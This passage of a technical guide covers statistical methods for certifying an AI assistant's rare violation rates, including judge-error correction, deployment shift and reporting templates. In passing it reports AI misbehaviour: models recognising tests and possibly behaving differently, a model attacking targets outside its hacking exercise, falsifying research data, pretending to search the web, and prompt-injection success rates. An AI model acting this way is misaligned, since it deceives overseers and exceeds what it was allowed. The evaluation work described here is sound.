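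Defensive sampling can provide an upper bound, but it may need more answers than ordinary sampling. Suppose a tenth of the answers come from the original model and the rest from an altered one that never produces a certain kind of leak. Only the original model's answers can bound the rate of that leak, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 3 million clean answers instead of 300,000. This problem is unavoidable because making some answers more likely makes others less likely. Without an assumption about which answers contain violations, the tester can't rule out that the altered model makes those answers less likely.

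The shop can still use these methods to find leaks to repair, compare versions of the assistant, or reject a bad version before running a full test. But it needs the 300,000 clean trials to certify a limit of 1 in 100,000 without further assumptions.

| Method | What is rare | Main assumption | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling with Clopper–Pearson | Prompts or answers | Trials are independent | Prompts and answers | Upper and lower bounds |
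| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton; Kim and colleagues) | Prompts | The alternative distribution covers every important kind of failure | Known prompt probabilities; Wu and Hilton's versions also need the model's weights | Estimate |
| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Prompts | Two parts of the activations are independent | Internal activations | Estimate |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Prompts | A fitted distribution matches the real activations | Internal activations | Estimate |
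| Splitting on severity (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts | A severity score leads towards the violation | Prompts and answers | Estimate |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao and colleagues) | Answers | The trained function keeps the partial answers that matter | Token probabilities | Estimate |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Answers | The unsafe version produces the same kinds of violation | Model weights | Estimate |
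| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | The riskiest prompts follow the assumed curve, and future prompts resemble the tested ones | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Estimate |
| Adding up harmful branches (Nazeri and colleagues) | Answers | Later text cannot undo harm | Token probabilities, and activations to guide the search | Lower bound for one prompt |

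## Correcting for a judge that mislabels answers

Certifying the shop's 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 answers without a leak, which would take a person 50 hours to read at a minute each. Most testers use a judge model instead. But if the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, an assistant that never leaks will still get about 30 flags and fail. Running the judge again won't reveal mistakes it makes consistently, so the tester has to compare some of its verdicts with human labels.

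### Working back from flags to leaks

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real leaks it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers it flags. If the assistant leaks with probability p, the judge flags a share q of all answers:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails if the TPR equals the FPR, because a flag then carries no information.

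Suppose the assistant leaks in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. In 100,000 answers, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of the answers, and 92% of its flags are false. A tester who knew both error rates exactly could still calculate the true leak rate as (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.1%.

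In practice, the tester has to estimate the FPR. If the tester runs the judge on 1,000 answers that people have labeled acceptable, it will wrongly flag about ten of them, and the estimate will have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, three times the leak rate the tester is looking for. The corrected leak rate is 0.44% if the judge wrongly flags 7 answers and −0.24% if it wrongly flags 13. The corrected rate is negative about 42% of the time.

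More judge labels cannot fix this, because they do not reduce the uncertainty in the FPR. A million of them would only narrow the estimate of the flagged rate to within about 0.02 points.

### A test that allows for the judge's errors

*Noisy but Valid*, the January 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues, builds this correction into a certification test. The null hypothesis is still that the violation rate is at or above the limit, α. The test has four steps:

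1. People label a random sample of answers, which contains n₁ violations and n₀ acceptable answers. The judge labels the same sample, which gives estimates of its TPR and FPR.
2. The tester converts the limit into a flagged rate, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. A model exactly at the limit would have this share of its answers flagged.
3. The judge labels a much larger set of n_J answers.
4. The model passes if the flagged share is below

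c = α′ − 1.645 √[α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

The first term under the root comes from the limited number of judge labels, and the other two from the uncertainty in the TPR and the FPR. Fewer human labels make the threshold stricter.

The paper's simulations use a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and 15 of the 100 human-labelled answers are violations. Then α′ is 27.5% and c is about 23.7%. The 10,000 judge labels contribute only 4% of the variance. By the paper's formula, a model with a 15% violation rate passes about 99% of the time. With the 100 human labels alone, it would pass about 76% of the time.

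The judge does not always help. Feng and colleagues prove that, for large samples, their test beats human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

In the example above, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.40, so the judge helps. The shop has a limit of 0.1% and a true leak rate of 0.05%. With the judge from the table, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is about 20, so the judge does not help. A judge with a 90% TPR would help the shop only if it flagged fewer than one acceptable answer in 4,400.

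The researchers also tried the method on two small models that classify toxic comments and on the safety of answers from Alpaca 7B. They report that it controlled false certification and, when the judge was good, did better than using human labels alone. It did worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. Limiting the estimates to a plausible range, such as a TPR above 80%, narrowed this gap, but wrong limits can make the test invalid.

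In one of their examples, a classifier mislabelled 41% of tweets, against a limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, an FPR of 53%. In three other samples, the estimate was between 0% and 16%. The inflated FPR raised α′, the limit on the flagged share, to 67%, so the classifier passed with 45% flagged. Overestimating the FPR is dangerous because some of the classifier's real errors are then counted as the judge's mistakes.

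### Where the approximation strains

The formula for c assumes that the estimates of the TPR and FPR roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when violations are rare. If an assistant leaks in 0.1% of its answers, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no leaks, in which case the TPR can't be estimated from it.

A sample with a few leaks can be worse than one with none. If it contains three leaks and the judge flags all three, the estimated TPR is 100% and its variance term is zero, so the formula treats the judge as certain to catch every leak. A judge that catches only half of all leaks would get this result one time in eight. If that judge also had no false positives, it would flag 0.075% of answers from an assistant that leaks 0.15% of the time, and with enough judge labels the assistant would pass.

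The abstract claims "finite-sample" control of false certification, but the theorem limits it to 5% plus an error that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, including the number of human-labelled violations. With three violations, that error could be large. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. A similar problem occurs in medical statistics, where Rogan and Gladen's normal-approximation interval is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

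For the judge in the table, the test also has almost no power. With 1,000 human-labelled acceptable answers and unlimited judge labels, an assistant that never leaks would pass only about 5% of the time, because the judge would have to make at least 16 false flags in that sample instead of the expected 10.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its TPR and FPR separately. The tester takes the flagged share in the large set and subtracts the judge's average error in a human-labelled random sample:

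estimate = flagged share in the large set − (flagged share − true leak share in the human-labelled sample).

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. The tester chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the judge is imperfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as any standard alternative. On human preferences between chatbots, its intervals were about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. Their simulations used true rates of 10% and above, but their variance formulas also apply to the shop. The table uses the same judge as before, with 1,000 randomly chosen human-labelled answers and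 unlimited judge labels.

| Method | Standard error if the true rate is 20% | Standard error if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.26 points | 0.10 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.57 points | 0.35 points |
| PPI | 0.53 points | 0.32 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.52 points | 0.096 points |

At a rate of 20%, using the judge helps as much as adding almost 5,000 human labels. At 0.1%, it helps only as much as adding about 80, and the two methods that give the judge full weight do worse than a method that ignores it.

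Even PPI++ can mislead when violations are rare. If the human-labelled sample contains no leaks, λ, the estimate and its standard error are all zero. The assistant then passes the test as Feng and colleagues write it. An assistant exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass this way at least 37% of the time after 1,000 human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its PPI software, partly because of evidence that PPI does badly with very few. Fifteen may be enough for common outcomes, but at a leak rate of 0.1%, 98.5% of samples of that size would contain no leak.

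### Having people read the flags

A judge is more useful to the shop as a filter. In a two-stage test, the judge checks every answer and people then read the ones it flags. This removes the false positives, assuming that people can recognise a leak, but the judge may still miss some leaks.

If the assistant leaks with probability p, people will confirm a leak in a share TPR × p of all answers. After n independent answers with no confirmed leaks, the 95% upper bound on TPR × p is about 3/n, so the bound on the leak rate itself is about

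3 / (TPR × n).

| Judge's TPR | Answers needed to certify the 0.1% limit | Flags people read if the FPR is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 30 |
| 90% | 3,328 | 33 |
| 50% | 5,990 | 60 |
| 20% | 14,977 | 150 |

This takes little human time even if the judge is mediocre. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to look for faults in tests of AI agents. They calculated that, to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts had a fault, they needed about 120 clean transcripts if software caught half the faults, or 75 if human reviewers, who also miss some, caught 80%.

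The calculation needs a lower bound on the TPR because an estimate may be too high. Suppose the judge catches 90 of 100 known leaks. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for the TPR and 2.5% for the leak count. The lower bound on the TPR is then 82.4%, and certification takes about 4,480 answers. If the judge catches 9 of 10 known leaks, the lower bound is only 55.5%, and certification takes about 6,650 answers.

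Known leaks can come from an earlier version of the assistant or from one told to leak. These leaks may be easier to spot than the ones that matter. Mohl and colleagues found so few clear faults in ordinary transcripts that they created artificial ones to develop their software, but they didn't use the artificial faults to measure the software's performance.

The tester should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm that 5 of those are leaks. They then read a random 500 of the other 9,900 and find one more leak. Each sampled answer represents 9,900/500 = 19.8 unflagged answers, so that one leak adds 19.8 to the estimated total. The estimate is then about 25 leaks, and the judge's estimated TPR is about 20%.

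This figure is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge checking agents that handled customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault the study identified. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

To certify a leak rate of at most 0.1% without assuming anything about the judge's TPR, people would have to read almost 3,000 unflagged answers without finding a leak, about as many as if there were no judge. The two-stage test reduces this reading only by assuming that the judge catches unknown leaks as reliably as known ones.

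Dividing the answers into groups can help a little. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that reading more answers from groups in which the judge is unreliable cut the human work by up to 12.9%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups answers by the model's stated confidence. Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful, because the guarantee comes from random sampling within each group. For the shop, grouping answers by whether the assistant opened another customer's record is more promising.

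Reviewers should not know which answers the judge flagged. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the raters never saw the judge's verdict, and the researchers reweighted the results to correct for oversampling rare verdicts. The shop can hide the judge's verdicts from its reviewers by mixing flagged and unflagged answers in random order.

### When the error rates change

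A TPR measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a Rogan–Gladen calibration for a new model requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both models' answers. PPI avoids this assumption if people label a random sample of the new model's answers, but they must repeat the labelling for every version.

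*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. On answers to unmodified harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. These accuracies are lower than a complete test would give, because the researchers labelled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged, which left out most plain refusals, and then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless answers. Most of the flags were wrong. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) to be harmful. In the LEST study, people confirmed only 19 of 312 flagged failures (6%).

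False positives also accumulate when an attacker, or a tester imitating one, keeps trying. In one comparison in the same paper, an attack that tries many random variations of each request had the most apparent successes but the fewest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

Changing the prompt can change the judge's errors as well as the model's answers. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small judges agreed with a leading model on nearly four-fifths of answers but under-reported compliance more than twentyfold. They labelled compliant answers as evasive, especially when the request was about fiction or in the past tense. On one set of answers, some small judges labelled none as compliant, while people labelled many as compliant. Counting how often a judge uses each label is easy and would reveal an error this large.

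A metamorphic test can mislead if the judge detects leaks at different rates before and after a transformation. Suppose the assistant leaks 20% of the time whether a request is in the present or the past tense, but the judge detects 90% of leaks for present-tense requests and 45% for past-tense ones. If the judge has no false positives, it flags 18% of answers to present-tense requests and 9% of answers to past-tense ones, so rewording appears to halve the leak rate. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's true positive rate (TPR) separately for each transformation.

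*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how models respond to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The group of judges chosen for the benchmark missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so a perfectly safe model would have about 38% of its answers flagged. According to the report, these rates are not precise estimates, but the judges are stable enough to grade systems against a fixed reference. This works only if the judges' error rates are similar for every system. If they flagged 35% of one system's safe answers instead of 37.9%, that system's corrected rate would be off by about 6 percentage points.

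The judge's instructions matter too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that methods using the same judge model differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. The best had FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9% on two datasets, and even the lower figure is 39 times the shop's limit.

A judge's error rates can also change with language. Government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages, with prompts that included requests for private information. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the judge was promising as a baseline but that people were still needed for subtle cases. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, so the same answer showed signs of both refusal and compliance. *Challenges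 and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to state whether they validated the judge in each language. A shop that serves customers in Spanish needs to check the judge on Spanish answers known to contain leaks.

### Errors that the judge shares with the model

If an assistant fails to treat "the family in the blue house next door" as identifying a customer, a judge built on a similar model may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in tests of knowledge. Judges marked wrong answers as right when the judges would have made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer. The paper recommends checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.

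Adding a second judge may not help much. If two judges each miss 10% of leaks, only 1% of leaks will get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10% will if they make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by looking at answers that all the other judges had got wrong. On these, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

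Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, because different kinds of judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings did not. For the shop, an exact search for the planted phone number is a better second check than another language model, because it fails for different reasons.

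### What no judge can settle

Every correction above assumes the human labels are correct. Suppose a customer asks whether their neighbour has an account, and the assistant answers "yes". One reviewer may call this a leak of personal data and another may not. Until the shop decides whether such answers are violations, the judge's TPR on them is undefined. If reviewers disagree about 1% of all answers, the uncertainty is ten times the shop's limit, and collecting more labels will not reduce it.

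Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw a prompt again, and Feng and colleagues leave disputed labels to future work. A majority vote labels every answer but does not settle what should count as harm. The shop's privacy officer has to decide that, preferably before the test, and the tester can report how many labels depended on the decision.

Other violations cannot be seen in the conversation. For example, the assistant may email an order confirmation to the address on the customer's account, and the transcript will look correct to any judge. But if the customer has given up that address and someone else now uses it, the email has disclosed the order to a stranger. The shop could discover this from delivery records or a complaint.

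## What a test result says about real use, and how to report it

Suppose people read 2,995 replies to requests drawn at random from the shop's pool and found no leaks. The leak rate for that pool is then below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But customers write their own requests, and the result bounds the leak rate for those requests only if something links them to the pool.

Let Q(x) be the probability of request x in the test and P(x) its probability in real use. The test bounds the first of these averages, while the shop needs to know the second:

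μ(Q) = Σ Q(x) × p(x) and μ(P) = Σ P(x) × p(x).

Suppose the assistant leaks whenever a customer attaches a photo of a parcel label, and never otherwise. If the pool contains no photos, μ(Q) is 0 and the assistant passes a test of any size. But μ(P) is the share of real requests that include such a photo, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Kaur makes the same argument in general terms, with harmful prompts that are extremely rare in the test but make up almost all real use. A clean result therefore puts no bound on the violation rate in use without an assumption that links P to Q.

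### Assumptions that link the test to real use

The tester could assume that no request is much more common in real use than in the test. If the probability P(x) of each request x in real use is at most W times its probability Q(x) in the test, then the failure rate in real use, μ(P), is at most W times the failure rate in the test, μ(Q). With W = 5, an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for the test pool becomes an upper bound of 0.5% for real use.

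No value of W is large enough if customers send something the pool never contains. Suppose a share δ of real requests are of such kinds and the rest follow Q. The assistant might leak on every new kind of request, so the most the tester can say is

μ(P) ≤ (1 − δ) × μ(Q) + δ.

If 1% of requests are new, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Testing ten times as many requests from the old pool lowers it only to 1.01%, so the tester would do better to find out what the new requests are.

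### Benchmark prompts and real queries

Kaur measured how closely two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries on a measure based on shared words, and 0.19 and 0.055 on a measure based on meaning.

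Some of this gap is expected, because real queries cover so many subjects that they may not resemble one another much either. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. The comparison also covers only ordinary queries. A benchmark of attacks could be far from these and still close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

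Violation rates are more direct evidence than wording of how well a test reflects real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared real ChatGPT use with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which had caused violations in earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed sexual content in reply to 6.7% of the relevant challenging prompts, but in 0.11% of all its real replies. The second rate covers replies on every topic, so the gap alone is not surprising. The results for extremism are more worrying. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on that topic, yet the rate in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

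### Sampling from records of use

If the shop's logs show how common each type of request is, the tester can reweight existing results by P/Q, as in the earlier courier example. In stratified sampling, the tester instead decides in advance how many requests of each type to test. Suppose that, of the people who ask for someone else's data, 90% claim to be neighbours, 9% couriers and 1% police officers. The table gives the 95% upper bounds after 3,000 trials without a leak.

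| Type of request | 3,000 trials in proportion to use | 1,000 trials of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.11% | 0.30% |
| Couriers | 1.1% | 0.30% |
| Police officers | 9.5% | 0.30% |
| All three, weighted by use | 0.10% | 0.27% |

The stratified plan gives a weaker bound on today's average, but that bound still holds if the mix of requests changes. If couriers came to make up half of all requests, the stratified plan would still limit the average to below 0.30%, while the proportional plan would limit it only to about 0.55%. Neither plan covers a fourth type of request that was not in the logs.

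Williams and colleagues sampled from logs on a much larger scale. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They used a judge model to count violations in these replies and forecast the rate in real use. After the new model's release, they compared the forecast with the actual rate.

In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer. For GPT-5.4, however, replaying was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay as it was for the previous model. Replaying came closer to the real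 rate in 11 of 20 categories.

The largest error was 21-fold. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So a tester who samples the right prompts can still get the wrong rate by running them on a slightly different system.

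Replayed conversations are only a sample, so they can miss failures. A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Sampling risky conversations more often can help catch rare failures, but it can't cover requests that nobody could make before. If the shop now lets its assistant issue refunds, the old logs will contain no conversations in which it could have issued one.

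Outside testers rarely have a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts using WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent private logs.

### Models that suspect a test

Even realistic prompts may not produce realistic behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. It often recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

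Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests, but newer models still sometimes identify them as possible tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations. In separate tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the figure was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days. A test does not bound a system's violation rate in use if the system acts differently when tested.

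### Average users and attackers

An average over requests is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who is looking for the worst one. In the earlier example where one request in 1,000 always causes a leak, the mean rate is 0.1%, but an attacker only has to find that request. The attacker's success depends on the highest p(x) among the requests they can find, including those that no ordinary customer would write.

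The tester can still make a claim about a specific search. The claim should name the procedure, the attacker's access to the system and the budget, and should count each whole campaign as one trial. Kaur adds that a campaign counts as a new trial only if it has a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier campaigns. If 30 such campaigns of up to 50 messages all fail, the success rate of that procedure with that budget is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 failed campaigns.

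The bound applies only to the number of attempts tested. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a test with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each scenario has a fixed success rate and the attempts are independent, the rate within 100 attempts could range from 8.5%, if attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest, to 45%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed even more often. The attacks also came from contests held before Astra's release, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks designed specifically for it.

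### When a result expires

A violation rate applies to the whole system, including the model's instructions and tools, so changing either can make an old result useless. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. When its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%.

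A single change of wording can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

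Requests also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that a typical violation rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. The shop should therefore treat its result as out of date after any change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards, and should regularly compare new requests with the pool.

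### Testing for a change in behaviour

If another company hosts the model, the shop may not know that the model has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a sequential test for this problem, which they call behaviour shift auditing. The tester sends each prompt to the old and new versions, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for toxicity, for example. The old version's score is b and the new version's is b′.

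The test is a bet that the two versions differ. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each version. The bettor starts with $1, and each prompt multiplies the money by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

The tolerance, ε, sets how large a change the tester will accept. If ε is 0 and the versions behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair. As before, the chance of reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs. A positive tolerance reduces the winnings slightly on every prompt, so that changes within the tolerance don't make money on average.

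Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models in ten stages and scored the toxicity of the models' answers. For Llama 3 8B, their test detected the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs, and larger changes needed fewer prompts to detect. When nothing had changed, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. In a test of translation quality, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator.

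These numbers are too optimistic for rare leaks. A toxicity score gives some information on every prompt, but a leak score is almost always 0 for both versions, which leaves the money unchanged. The method keeps φ between −½ and ½, so one new leak can at most double the money, and reaching $20 takes at least five leaks. If the new version leaks on 1% of prompts, five leaks take 500 prompts on average. At 0.2%, they take 2,500. The shop could detect many changes sooner by scoring something more common, such as whether the assistant opens another customer's record.

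The test is not designed to catch isolated changes such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only after a particular trigger. Finding no change also doesn't renew the old certificate, because the leak rate could have risen from 0.05% to 0.15% without producing enough leaks for the test to detect.

### A reporting template

A report should let a reader recalculate the bound and see what it covers. The table shows invented results for the shop.

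| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For this version and these settings, the probability that the assistant leaks in reply to a request drawn from this pool is below 0.1% |
| Trial | One request in a new conversation, with the database restored, and one reply, including attempted actions |
| Prompts and repeats | 4,500 random draws, with replacement, from a pool of 2,000 requests; 1,789 different requests came up; one reply per draw |
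| Count | 0 confirmed leaks in 4,500 valid trials; 3 other runs void because the database did not reset |
| Bound | 0.099%, with 95% confidence |
| Dependence | Independent draws, so no correction for a claim about the pool; many paraphrases in the pool, so no claim about new requests |
| Judge errors | 90 of 100 known leaks caught, so a true positive rate of at least 82.4%; people read all 46 flagged replies and a random 500 of the rest |
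| Relations tested | Politer wording and Spanish: no leaks in 200 valid pairs each. Same request from the order's owner: correct number given in 194 of 200 |
| Search for attacks | No success in 30 independent campaigns of up to 50 messages; 9 successes in 10 against a version known to leak |
| Stopping rule | 4,500 valid trials, fixed in advance; a pass only with no confirmed leaks |
| Version and date | Model identifier, instructions version 14, temperature 0.7, tools for reading orders, sending emails and adding notes; 16–18 November 2026 |
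| Coverage of real use | 10 of 1,000 later requests were of kinds absent from the pool |

As before, the 5% risk of error is split between the leak count and the judge. The count alone then gives a bound of 0.082%, and allowing for leaks the judge may miss raises it to 0.099%. If the judge's record on known leaks does not predict how well it catches unknown ones, the 500 unflagged replies support only a weaker bound of about 0.6%. The last row matters even more to the manager. If 1% of real requests are of untested kinds, the bound for real use is about 1.1%, and that does not yet allow for the small sample of later requests.

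Kaur's template has 22 fields for each category of harm. One is the attack procedure's success rate against a model known to be unsafe, which the shop gives in its row on attacks. Ortin also asks for the time of day and the computing resources used. Ortin's worked example lists the random seed as "seed unavailable", which is more useful than leaving the row out.

### Comparison with a recent system card

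Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both violations and trials. None of the documents described how strongly the trials depended on one another.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published about two months later, gives both numbers for its replay test. The company took 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking.

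If the tasks are independent, these counts give a 95% upper bound of 0.083% on Astra's rate of severe flags. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.1% for the difference between the models, however many tasks led to flags for both. Tasks from the same employee or the same code are probably related, so the real uncertainty is larger. The bound also doesn't cover misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

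OpenAI is fairly careful about coverage in the card. It describes the replay result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers. Astra had no failures in several of the tests of whether models respect restrictions, but OpenAI warns that in these tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A dated change log helps with the version row. For example, on September 22 OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores because it had run those tests with the wrong settings.

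Another result in the card shows why prompts and repeats need their own row. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The 95% upper bound on the rate of falsification is about 0.26%, but it applies only to that task.
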